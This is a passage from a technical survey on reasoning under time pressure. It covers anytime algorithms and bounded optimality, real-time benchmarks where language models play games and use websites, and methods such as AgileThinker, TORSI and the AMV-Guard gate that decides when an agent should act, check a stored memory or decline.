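The growth factor gᵢ is Sᵢ₊₁/Sᵢ. Dividing by Sᵢ gives gᵢ ≤ r − r/gᵢ₋₁. Since g + r/g is at least 2√r for any positive g, each growth factor is smaller than the last by at least 2√r − r. If r is below 4, this amount is positive, so the growth factors would eventually fall below 1. The total time would then shrink, which is impossible.

The factor of 4 measures what the agent loses by not knowing when the interruption will come. A processor four times as fast would make up for it. A prediction can also reduce the loss. The agent can scale its runs so that one ends exactly at the predicted time. That run will have taken half the elapsed time, and the guarantee of a quarter still holds if the prediction is wrong. But Angelopoulos and colleagues show that such a schedule is extremely fragile. If the interruption comes a moment early, the agent loses that run and is left with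 one that took about a quarter of the elapsed time.

Angelopoulos and Kamali suggest leaving a margin before the predicted interruption. If an agent plans to finish 10% early and the prediction is right, it will have a completed run that took 45% of the elapsed time. It can still use that run if the interruption comes up to 10% early.

These guarantees cover only running time, so the answer may still be wrong. An agent that acts on the result of the longest finished run is still acting without a check, unless the algorithm includes one. A quarter of the time may also produce much more or much less than a quarter of the quality. In the sorter, Quick takes a fifth as long as Slow and reads 60% of letters correctly, but a planner that needs an hour to find any route would have none after fifteen minutes.

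### Accepting a program that is nearly the best

Exact bounded optimality is hard to achieve for anything much more complicated than the sorter, and a small change in the machine can change which program is best. For example, if Slow took six seconds, it would finish only at the ten-second limit and add nothing to the sequence. Computer scientists have a similar problem when comparing ordinary algorithms, so they usually ignore constant factors in speed and look at how running time grows with the size of the task.

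Russell and Subramanian adapted this idea. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here V* is a program's lowest expected payoff in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine running k times as fast. A program that meets this standard can match any other on hard tasks if its machine is k times as fast, but this guarantee has little practical value if k is very large. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because letters would keep arriving at the same rate during the extra time.

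With this looser standard, one program can serve for many kinds of deadline. The designer finds a good program for each of the fixed deadlines 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the machine runs them in that order. In Russell and Subramanian's three-program example, this general-purpose sequence runs on a machine four times as fast as the original and reaches a quality of 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. A sequence designed for the random ten-second deadline runs on the original machine and reaches 0.2 after two seconds and 0.5 after seven. The general-purpose sequence never has the lower quality of the two, although its designer knew nothing about the deadline.

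However, it has no rule for when to stop if delay reduces the value of acting and no signal comes. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving it an "aspiration level", a quality at which it stops and acts. This is a satisficing standard like Simon's acceptance price, and someone who knows how much value is lost by delay has to calculate the level beforehand.

### What the designer has to know

The best sequence depends on the accuracy and run time of every program and on the distribution of deadlines. Russell and Subramanian showed that a designer can use practice letters to learn the programs and estimate their quality. If each learned program is within ε of the best one with its run time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the truth, the finished machine's payoff is within ε + 2δ of the best possible. They assumed that the designer already knew the run times and the distribution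 of deadlines. They also assumed that new letters would resemble the practice letters, which might not be true during a rush of handwritten holiday cards.

These distributions are harder to learn for a robot that must plan a task and finish it before a deadline. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) studied a robot that has several rough plans and must choose which to work out in detail. The researchers estimated planning and execution times from past runs, and proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard even if the execution times are known. Their best method met the deadline in 48% of simulated navigation runs and 53% of runs in which the robot moved objects. Always choosing the plan with the lowest average time succeeded in 43% and 48%, a difference within the margins of error. A method that learned without estimating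 the distributions needed 10,000 training trials and succeeded in 42% and 10%.

Even a designer who knows the distributions perfectly may accept a rare disaster when maximising the average. Suppose one letter in 10,000 holds a medical sample, and putting it in the wrong bin does as much harm as 10,000 correct deliveries do good. If the designer ignores this harm, the machine runs all three programs and misroutes one sample in five. Counting the harm lowers the average payoff of a misread letter from 0 to about −1, and Quick's quality drops to 0.2, no better than rejecting. The best design is then Medium followed by Slow, which rejects 30% of letters instead of 10% and still misroutes about one sample in twelve.

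Penalizing the disaster makes it less frequent but sets no limit on how often it happens. The machine also treats every letter alike, because each program has a single quality value for all letters. If a program gave a confidence score for each address, the machine could reject only the doubtful ones.

### Robots that keep moving while they think

The time a moving robot can spend planning depends on what is around it, so it has no fixed deadline. In *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose how long a robot should follow its current plan while it computes the next one. Following the current plan for longer gives the robot time to compute a better one but makes it slower to react.

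On three simulated obstacle courses, the robot reached its goal in 97%, 100% and 99% of runs. With the fixed commitment that had the best overall success rate, it reached the goal in 73%, 63% and 92%. In a block-pushing task, the program always chose the same commitment and only matched the best fixed one, probably because nothing disturbed the simulation and finishing early earned no reward. Collisions on the obstacle courses incurred a penalty of 3,000 points, so how much the robot avoided them depended on the size of that penalty, which its designers had picked.

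A designer can set a separate limit for each kind of failure instead of applying a single penalty to all of them. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) does this for a simulated robot that moves through a building while a small language model interprets a corridor sign or a delivery request. The interpretation can take most of a minute on the robot's own computer. Meanwhile, the robot follows its old plan and calculates the latest moment, up to ten seconds ahead, at which it could start braking and stay clear of walls and pedestrians. The calculation includes margins for errors in the predicted paths of the robot and the people. The robot brakes at that moment unless a new plan has already passed the same clearance check. Because braking never waits for the language model, the robot's movement is no less safe however slow the model is.

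Iqbal then tested how much reasoning the robot had time for. A policy passed only if 1,500 simulated missions gave strong evidence that close calls stayed below 3%, wrong decisions below 5% and late arrivals below 10%. When the model answered immediately, the robot made a wrong decision in 25% of missions with signs and 37% of deliveries. Full reasoning cut these figures to 1% and 2%, and the robot met all three limits on a desktop computer and on an onboard computer running no other tasks.

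When the onboard computer also had to process what the robot perceived, full reasoning made too many missions late. For signs, the only policy that then passed limited reasoning to 256 tokens. For deliveries, the policies that passed set a limit for each request, nearly always 640 tokens. As with the mail sorter, the best program depended on the machine's speed.

The robot never hit anyone while moving. But the simulated pedestrians never gave way, and they walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the main missions and in 32% of the trials where the onboard computer ran the language model in real time. Iqbal counted these contacts separately and set no limit for them, so a policy could pass even if the robot often stopped in somebody's path.

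## Language models playing games that do not wait for them

A language model that plays a game usually has unlimited time for each move, because the test program freezes the game until the model answers. *AutoPILOT* (2026), a paper about software for real-time play, notes that most game agents still work this way. Their scores measure how well they choose, but not how long they take. In the past year or so, several research groups have left the game running instead. If the model hasn't answered, the game continues with a default action, such as Mario running towards an enemy. The model's answer applies to whatever situation exists when it arrives.

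### Fifty tasks on three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 50 tasks that keep changing whether or not the model acts. Twenty are games, including Snake and the board game Gomoku. The other 30 take place on imitation websites, where the model might have to win a live auction for under $3,600 or reserve a cinema seat before it becomes unavailable.

The model receives a screenshot once a second, with a list of the things it can click, and replies with an action such as a click, a key press or a wait. If its reply contains no valid action, the program waits on its behalf. The researchers used three clocks. The paused clock stops the task while the model reasons, and the wall clock lets it run for as long as the model really takes to answer. The token clock removes differences in server speed by charging for the tokens the model writes. A reply of n tokens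 takes effect after

Δt = n / (Bf)

simulated seconds, where f is the number of screenshots per second and B the number of tokens the model can write between screenshots. With f = 1 and B = 64, a model that writes 640 tokens acts ten seconds after the screenshot it is responding to, and misses the ones in between.

Six models ran on all three clocks. At their low reasoning setting, they completed these percentages of the tasks:

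| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60 | 54 | 28 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 24 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 34 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16 | 22 | 16 |

The wall-clock figures match the first of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's score ranged from 14% to 24% across those runs, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the drops at the top of the table are much larger.

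OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best when the tasks ran in real time. At high reasoning effort, it completed 42% to 44% of the tasks in each of three runs, and 36% of the tasks in all three. It took about four seconds per decision. Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions instead of writing text, took less than half a second per decision but completed only 12% of the tasks on average. Jev can't read screenshots and attempted only the website tasks, of which it completed about a fifth.

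Tang and colleagues also had 27 people try the tasks. People completed 72% of the games, while the best model completed 32%. But they completed only 7% of the website tasks, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules, although participants had unlimited time to read the instructions before starting. Many of the website deadlines were probably too short for an ordinary user, so a model that missed one was not necessarily slower than a person.

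More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused. On the token clock, it lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. On the wall clock, nine models ran with both low and high reasoning. Averaged over three runs, six scored 3 to 7 points higher with low reasoning, and the other three scored about a point higher with high reasoning.

Giving the models more time did not fully close the gap. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), GPT-6 Astra still scored 18 points lower with the environment running at one sixty-fourth of its normal speed than with it paused. Some tasks may be hard simply because they keep changing. Slow answers also leave time for fewer moves. When *OmniGameArena* (2026) counted thinking time against the game clock, each player made about 18 moves per game instead of about 42, and many more matches ended in low-scoring draws.

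### Too much thought, stale information and bad timing

Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review the failed wall-clock runs and assign each a main cause. Timing was the main cause in 41% of the 2,326 failures it could label. This figure is rough, since GPT-6 Astra was also one of the models under test.

The most common timing failure, at 19%, was thinking for too long. In Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that it had ten seconds for each move but kept confirming the coordinates, though this was unlikely to change its move. Its first decision took 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds, so it ran out of time and lost the game.

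In another 9%, the model missed a change. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to close bookings for cancelled cruises. It did so correctly, but an update then reopened bookings for one of the cruises. Six seconds later, the model received a screenshot of the reopened cruise, but it waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving customers able to book a cruise that wasn't running.

In the remaining 13%, the model acted when it should have waited, or waited when it should have acted. In a driving game, for example, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road with clear pavement to the right, waited one second and crashed. The three models with no adjustable reasoning setting almost never failed by thinking too long, but they misjudged whether to act in 26% of their failures, about twice the rate of the others.

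### Tetris and the right amount of thought

Tang and colleagues use Tetris to explain why no fixed amount of reasoning suits a whole game. While a piece is far above the stack, the model can compare several places to put it. As the piece gets close, the model must stop comparing so there is time to turn and slide the piece.

Suppose a model writes 64 tokens a second, and a piece falls one row every 0.45 seconds with 18 empty rows below it. The model has 8.1 seconds, or about 520 tokens, to choose a placement and move the piece there. Later, the stack is higher and the game is faster, so a piece has five rows to fall at 0.2 seconds each, which leaves the model one second, or 64 tokens. Missing the deadline is also more harmful at this stage, because a misplaced piece near the top can end the game, whereas early on it leaves a gap.

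Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measured how a slow model performs in Tetris and five other types of game. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks and is separate from Tang and colleagues' benchmark of almost the same name. The models read text descriptions instead of screenshots, and their last action continues while they think. The researchers compared Jev, which took about half a second per response, with GPT-6.1-sol, which took 19 seconds. A score of 100 means reaching a set target, such as 260 lines in Tetris.

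| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, running | Jev, paused | Jev, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (obstacle running) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

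GPT-6.1-sol was by far the better Tetris player when the game was paused, but it cleared no lines when the game was running. Its median response took 31 seconds. At the slowest speed in the test, a piece falls through an empty 20-row board in nine seconds, so several pieces would usually have landed before the model answered.

Even a short delay can make a safe move fatal. In one Snake game, turning left was safe in the position the model was given. The model took 824 milliseconds to answer, but the snake moved every 667. When the turn took effect, the snake was one square further down and ran into a deadly decoy. Checking that the left turn was safe would have taken still more time and applied only to the old position.

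### Pairing a fast player with a slow planner

One response is to use two models. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which has three games. The player crosses a busy road in Freeway, collects food that soon disappears in Snake, and cooks with a partner in Overcooked. Each game advances after the model generates a set number of tokens. If the agent has no action ready by then, the program applies a default action. The player keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands still in Overcooked.

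The agent AgileThinker runs two DeepSeek models in parallel. A reasoning model, R1, works continuously on a long plan, starting from a game position that soon goes out of date. Near the end of each step, a faster model, V3, reads the current position and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses the next move.

On a scale from 0 to 1, V3 alone scored an average of 0.89 on easy levels of the three games and 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker scored 0.88 and 0.50. R1 alone scored 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step but 0.05 with 4,000, while AgileThinker scored 0.90 and 0.58. In one Snake game, V3 chased the nearest food into a trap. R1 had found that this food led to a collision, but it was still reasoning about an old position. The two models avoided the trap when used together.

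When R1 was cut off at the deadline, it scored 0.01 in a test where V3 scored 0.39, because its interrupted reasoning usually contained no action. AgileThinker makes some use of the unfinished reasoning, much as an anytime algorithm does. It also runs two models at once, so some of its advantage may come from extra computing power.

The steps in these games are very long. DeepSeek took about six minutes to generate 8,000 tokens, so a car in Freeway moved only once every six minutes. When the steps were timed by a real clock at that interval, AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, compared with 0.24 for V3 alone, but only 0.45 in Snake, compared with 0.37. Wen and colleagues show that a fast model can use a slow model's unfinished plan, but they do not show that this would work at the speed of real traffic.

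For faster games, *The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) paired a slow model that needs about 1.5 seconds per response with a fast model that acts 15 times a second. Passing the slow model's internal signals directly to the fast model, instead of having it write advice, improved scores by 57% in Ms. Pac-Man and 28% in Road Runner. Across seven Atari games and a driving simulator, this method helped only where written advice already beat the fast model playing alone.

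Pan and colleagues moved the slow thinking out of the game altogether. In their method, TORSI, Jev plays alone, and GPT-6.1-sol acts as its teacher between games:

1. Jev plays practice tasks with the clock running, and the teacher studies its failures.
2. The teacher goes back to saved positions in a paused or slowed game and tries other moves.
3. The teacher drafts short instructions, such as releasing Mario's jump button before jumping again, and Jev tries them at full speed.
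4. Jev plays a separate set of tasks with the revised instructions, and the researchers adopt them only if its average score rises.

After two rounds, Jev's average on new tasks had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games. The practice mattered more than the written analysis. With instructions based only on past failures, the average was 13.1 after one round. Adding practice by the teacher alone gave 14.1, adding practice by Jev alone gave 13.1, and adding both gave 19.4. The variants did not get equal amounts of practice, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts.

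TORSI's check has no time limit because step 4 happens before the instructions are used. Jev still acts unchecked during play, but it follows tested instructions. The second round's instructions for Mario and Temple failed the test, so Jev kept the earlier ones. The check is limited by its tasks, which all came from the same six types of game. When the researchers gave the instructions to a larger model, StartLux 27B, its average rose but it got worse at Tetris and Temple.

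### Training a model on a running clock

AgileThinker's designers decide in advance how to divide each step between planning and reacting. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, tried to teach one model to make that decision itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on versions of Frogger and Snake. It made several attempts at each game, and the training reinforced the reasoning and moves in the attempts that scored best. The training did not penalize tokens directly. If the model thought for too long, a car hit the frog and the score fell, so how much a delay lowered the score depended on the traffic.

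The researchers collected all the training games on a running clock, so the training data included games that the model lost before it finished reasoning. They also inserted each new position into the model's reasoning as soon as the game produced it. A model halfway through planning a move upwards could then change its plan if a car had entered the lane.

The last part was to raise the time pressure gradually. The game first advanced once every 1,600 tokens, and this interval shrank every 40 training steps until it reached its target at step 640. At training step n the interval was

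Δₙ = 1600 × ρ^⌊n/40⌋, where ρ = (target/1600)^(40/640).

For a target of 50 tokens, ρ is about 0.805, so each reduction cut the interval by about a fifth. The model had 1,600 tokens per move at first, then 1,288, then 1,037, and so on, so it could learn to play well before it had to play quickly.

The researchers added these parts one at a time in Snake. The table shows the share of the maximum reward the model earned on the kinds of task it had trained on and on a new kind, in which it had to eat numbered food in order.

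| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | New task, 200 tokens | New, 100 | New, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused game | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Running clock | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + updates during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

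The running clock made the largest difference. Updates helped mainly at 200 tokens per move, perhaps because a model with only 50 tokens has little reasoning to revise. Gradual pressure helped most on familiar tasks at the faster speeds and added only 0.03 on the new task at 50 tokens.

On a new Frogger task that required a round trip across the road, with 50 tokens per move, the model trained on a paused game was hit while still reasoning in every game. A model trained with S1, which cuts off the reasoning and forces an answer at each deadline, was never hit while reasoning but lost 76% of its games through bad moves. Schneider and colleagues' model, which learned when to stop reasoning, won 69% of its games, losing 12% through bad moves and 19% while still reasoning. With 400 tokens per move, S1 won 97% of games and their model won 95%, so learning when to stop helped only when time was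 short.

AgileThinker earned only 18% of the reward on new tasks in the same tests. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' results, because these games allowed at most 400 tokens per step, while theirs allowed at least 4,000, and both parts of AgileThinker came from the small model trained on paused games. Schneider and colleagues tested their own method on one small model in two simple games, so it may not carry over to larger models or richer settings.

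### When late answers do not count

A model's best answers may be the ones that take longest. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested this with simulated laboratory decisions instead of games. A model reads measurements of a sample and accepts or rejects it. Accepting a good sample scores 1 point, accepting a bad one scores −1, and rejecting scores 0, with a tiny deduction for handling in every case. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample.

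The researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 make each of 1,200 decisions twice, once in a fast mode that answers directly and once in a thinking mode that can reason first. They then worked out what each mode would have delivered with a 2.1-second deadline. A common shortcut for this calculation is to multiply the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer.

| Mode | Answers on time | Average gain over rejecting | Shortcut's estimate | Gain delivered |
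|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 96% | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Thinking | 45% | 0.161 | 0.073 | 0.023 |

The shortcut makes thinking look better than fast mode, but it delivered less than half as much. The answers that arrived on time gained 0.051 on average, and the late ones 0.251. If a share t of the answers arrive on time, the shortcut overestimates the gain by

t(1 − t)(average gain of late answers − average gain of on-time answers),

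which here is 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002, or about 0.050. The error disappears if late and on-time answers are equally valuable.

Of the thinking-mode answers that met the deadline, 96% used no reasoning tokens. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens gained 0.53 on average, but none arrived in time. When the researchers repeated the test on 300 new decisions, the shortcut again overestimated thinking mode, but thinking mode did slightly better than fast mode, though the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the shortcut overestimates thinking mode is therefore stronger than the evidence that fast mode is better at 2.1 seconds.

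When Barazandeh and colleagues compared several models, the best choice also depended on the deadline. At 2.1 seconds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its fast mode did best. Claude Opus 5.5 gave much better answers, but most were late. From four seconds onwards, a faster and more expensive version of Opus did best. A busy server can also change which choice is best, even if the model stays the same. On one graphics processor running a smaller model, raising simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 cut the share of answers produced with thinking that met a 45-second deadline from 79% to 1%.

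An agent can request a thinking answer and a fast answer at the same time instead of choosing between the two modes. It uses the thinking answer if that arrives in time, otherwise the fast answer, and the default if neither arrives. In a replay of recorded answers, this did slightly better than the best single mode at each deadline, by 0.008 per decision on average, but cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive.

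These results depend on late replies triggering a default that does little harm. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if a late reply meant accepting the sample, late replies did far more harm, and at deadlines of four and six seconds the shortcut understated the advantage of thinking instead of overstating it.

### What a lost game leaves out

Losing a game harms nobody, and the scoring reflects this. Pan and colleagues score the furthest progress a player makes, so dying afterwards doesn't lower the score. In Wen and colleagues' Freeway, a player hit by a car goes back to the start, and in their Snake, dying lowers the score by as much as missing one piece of food. Tang and colleagues mark each task as passed or failed, so buying the wrong ticket counts the same as buying none, though only the wrong ticket would cost a customer money.

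This changes when an agent should act. Suppose success is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and a wrong action does harm L. The agent should act if its chance of success is above L/(1 + L). If a wrong action does no harm, any chance of success is worth taking. In the laboratory example L is 1, so the model should accept a sample only if it is more likely good than bad. If a wrong action does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the agent needs to be more than 99% sure. High scores in these games are therefore weak evidence that an agent would decline a risky action when it should.

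The training methods also depend on games being harmless. TORSI's teacher returns to saved positions and tries moves that might fail, and Schneider and colleagues slow the game down while the model learns. Neither is possible on a real road or with a customer's bank account unless somebody first builds an accurate enough simulation.

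## An assistant that decides when to re-check what it remembers

An assistant that works for the same people for months keeps notes between sessions, and some go out of date. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address. The customer supplied it sixty days ago, nothing has contradicted it since, and the assistant recorded a confidence of 0.72. The assistant should use the address without checking if it is posting routine printed documents, because confirming it would be more trouble than losing them. Before shipping something valuable, it should confirm the address, and hold the parcel if it can't.

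The stored address is the same in both cases, so a score that depends only on a note's age, source and confidence can't determine whether to check it. Much of the research on agents' memory is about improving the notes themselves. The benchmark *STALE* (2026), for example, tests whether a model detects when a new remark makes an older note obsolete, even if the remark doesn't mention the note. Wang and colleagues report that the best model scored 55.2%. A model with a perfect score would still have to decide whether to check an old address that nothing has contradicted.

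Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a program that sits between an agent's planner and its tools. Before the agent commits to an action, AMV-Guard compares the expected loss from acting, checking and declining.

### When to act, check or decline

A premise is something that must be true for an action to be right, such as the customer still living at the stored address. Let p be the probability that the premise is false, θ the loss from acting on a false premise, κ the loss from declining to act, and c the loss from running a check. The check gives the right answer with probability r, whether the premise is true or false.

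Acting unchecked has an expected cost of pθ, and declining costs κ. The third plan is to check, then act if the result is positive and decline if it is negative. Its expected cost is

c + p(1 − r)θ + sκ, where s = (1 − p)(1 − r) + pr.

The middle term covers missed errors, and s is the chance of a negative result, including false alarms.

Comparing these costs gives two thresholds. Acting is better than checking if θ is below

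θ₁ = (c + sκ) / (pr),

and checking is better than declining if θ is below

θ₂ = ((1 − s)κ − c) / (p(1 − r)).

Suppose p = 0.2, r = 0.9, κ = 1 and c = 0.05. Then s = 0.26, θ₁ = 0.31/0.18 ≈ 1.7, and θ₂ = 0.69/0.02 = 34.5. If one unit is $10, the assistant should send anything worth less than about $17 without checking, check the address for anything worth between about $17 and $345, and decline to send anything worth more.

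| Loss if the address is wrong (θ) | Cost of acting | Cost of checking first | Cost of declining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.00 | Act |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | Check |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | Check |
| 100 | 20.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Decline |

Checking is most useful at θ = 5, where acting and declining carry the same penalty and the agent is least certain which to choose. Wang and colleagues prove that the three choices always come in this order as θ rises. The middle choice, checking, disappears if its penalty is above 0.64.

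Doctors have used a similar rule for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without further testing above the upper one. This rule varies the probability, whereas Wang and colleagues vary the loss, but the same arithmetic applies to both. With θ fixed at 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the assistant should act if p is below about 2%, check if it is between 2% and 47%, and decline above that.

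The three-regime result assumes κ stays fixed while θ rises, which may not be realistic. A customer waiting for a $1,000 watch will probably mind a delay more than one waiting for a brochure. Apart from a small term for the check, both thresholds are proportional to κ, so the best action depends on how many times worse a wrong delivery is than no delivery. If κ and θ grow together, it may never be best for the assistant to decline.

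### Why an imperfect check is useless at very high stakes

The assistant stops checking when a mistake would be most serious because a positive result doesn't reduce the risk enough to justify sending the parcel. It lowers the chance of a wrong address from 20% to only 2.7%. When θ is 100, sending the parcel after a positive result still has an expected loss of 2.7, while declining has a loss of 1. The assistant would decline whatever the result, so by Howard's principle the check has no value.

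This happens whenever θ is above 37. Between 34.5 and 37, a positive result would lead the assistant to send the parcel, but the expected saving is too small to justify the check. The same thing happens when θ is low. A negative result raises the chance of a wrong address to 69%, so if θ is below about 1.4, the assistant would send the parcel even after that result.

A more reliable check raises the upper limit substantially. If r is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the assistant should keep checking until θ reaches 372. With a perfect check, there is no upper limit as long as the check costs less than (1 − p)κ, which is 0.8 here.

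A second check can also help. Suppose the assistant has two checks that are each right 90% of the time and err independently. At θ = 100, neither is worth making alone. But if both confirm the address, the chance that it is wrong falls to 0.3%. A plan to send the parcel only if both confirm it has an expected cost of 0.64, compared with 1 for declining. High stakes are therefore a reason to look for a better check, such as phoning the customer, before giving up on the action.

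### A score that never favours checking

Wang and colleagues show that if a designer scores a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of the action the agent has in mind, the score can never be positive.

If θ = 10, sending the parcel unchecked loses 2 on average. The check is positive 74% of the time, which lowers the expected loss of sending to 0.27, and negative 26% of the time, which raises it to 6.92. The average is 0.74 × 0.27 + 0.26 × 6.92, which is again 2. The check doesn't change where the customer lives, so if the assistant will send the parcel whatever the result, checking only adds its own cost. An agent that checked only when this score was positive would therefore never check.

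The check helps because the assistant can decline after a negative result, which replaces an expected loss of 6.92 with a loss of 1. The total expected loss is then 0.20 + 0.26 + 0.05 = 0.51, about half the loss from declining without a check. A useful score must therefore account for how the result could change the decision, as the value of computation does.

### Whether a language model can do this weighing itself

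Many agents leave such decisions to the language model rather than to a separate program. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models recognise when to decline to act. The researchers wrote a program that generated 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair was sound, and the other differed in a single detail that made acting wrong, such as a contradictory instruction or a broken tool. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models did so in less than half. A model that chose at random whether to act would get at most 25%.

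Some failures came from doing things in the wrong order. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, agents cancelled first, discovered only then that there was no suitable seat, and reported that the rebooking had failed.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, found that a model can weigh the cost of checking quite well if somebody gives it the probabilities. In their simplest test, one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The model can guess a box or check one first, and each check multiplies the eventual prize by a factor γ. If the likeliest box holds the prize with probability q, guessing it is worth q and checking it is worth

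γ(q + (1 − q)V),

where V is the value of playing on with the other boxes if that one is empty. With probabilities of 68%, 28% and 4% and γ = 0.2, guessing is worth 0.68 and checking only 0.19. With γ = 0.9, checking is worth 0.87.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best policy in 23% of 100 puzzles when it did not have the probabilities, and in 94% when it did. With reasoning turned off, it followed the best policy in only 20% of puzzles, even with the probabilities.

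The improvement was much smaller on more realistic tasks. Ding and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 factual questions, which it could answer from memory or after looking up a document. Each lookup reduced the value of a right answer by 35% to 90%.

| Policy | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never look anything up | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look it up | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 50.1% | 0.283 |
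| Model decides, given the probabilities | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Looking everything up more than doubled accuracy but earned slightly less than never looking anything up. Most of the gain came from letting the model reason about when to look things up, and the probabilities added little.

The agent also needs a way to estimate the probabilities. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide, differing from its accuracy by 0.62 on average. Ding and colleagues corrected it with a formula fitted to earlier questions, which cut the gap to 0.03. In another task, the model had to write code to read a data file whose format it didn't know, and a small separate program estimated the likely formats from the file's name. Training with these estimates gave an average reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 without them. Replacing them with wrong estimates stated at 95% confidence lowered the reward to 0.203,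 which was worse than the 0.251 from treating every format as equally likely.

A wrong answer does no harm here, as in most of the real-time games, so the model never has a reason to decline. Calibrate-Then-Act covers the choice between acting and checking, but not the option to decline or the size of the loss from a wrong answer.

### How AMV-Guard decides

AMV-Guard takes most of the decision away from the language model. It lets through actions that only read information, and treats each action that would change something as follows:

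1. It lists the action's premises. A language model and a set of rules taken from the tools' specifications each propose some. To text a contact, for instance, the agent needs a current phone number and a working cellular connection. A filter trained on earlier cases removes premises that have repeatedly proved irrelevant.
2. It estimates the chance that each premise is false. A statistical model does this from the note's age and source, the number of other notes that support or contradict it, and several other features. The language model's stated confidence is only one of these.
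3. It estimates the value of each available check, allowing for a change of decision, and makes the most valuable one if that value exceeds its cost.
4. If no single check is worth making, it looks for a pair that is.
5. After each result it updates its estimates and repeats the calculation. Once no check is worth making, it approves the action or declines.

If a check's result leaves at least a 95% chance that a premise is false, AMV-Guard returns the evidence to the agent, which can propose another action. AMV-Guard immediately declines an action that is known to depend on something no check can test.

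When both the phone number and the connection are in doubt, looking for pairs of checks keeps AMV-Guard from stopping too soon, as the one-step rule did in game programs. In development tests, AMV-Guard approved 17% of the safe actions when it looked one step ahead and all of them when it could look two steps ahead. The average amount of checking rose from the equivalent of 0.06 standard checks to 1.21.

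Calibration mattered just as much. When AMV-Guard used the raw confidence scores instead of its corrected estimates, it made no checks and let a harmful action through in 65.8% of cases, nearly the same rate as with no gate. With the corrected estimates, it let no harmful actions through.

AMV-Guard is also more cautious than the formula with three regimes. In the main tests, it could approve an action only if the expected loss was at most 0.5 and the chance of losing more than 0.5 was at most 5%. In the address example, these limits would let the assistant act unchecked only up to θ = 0.5, instead of 1.7. After one positive result, it could act up to θ = 18.5, instead of 34.5.

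### Results on a simulated phone

The main experiment used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone on which an agent sends messages and changes settings. Wang and colleagues let the agent store what it had learned in one session, then often changed something without telling it, such as a contact's number. They also made some checks noisy or unavailable, and made others contradict each other. They ran each of the 640 test cases three times, with different random results from the checks.

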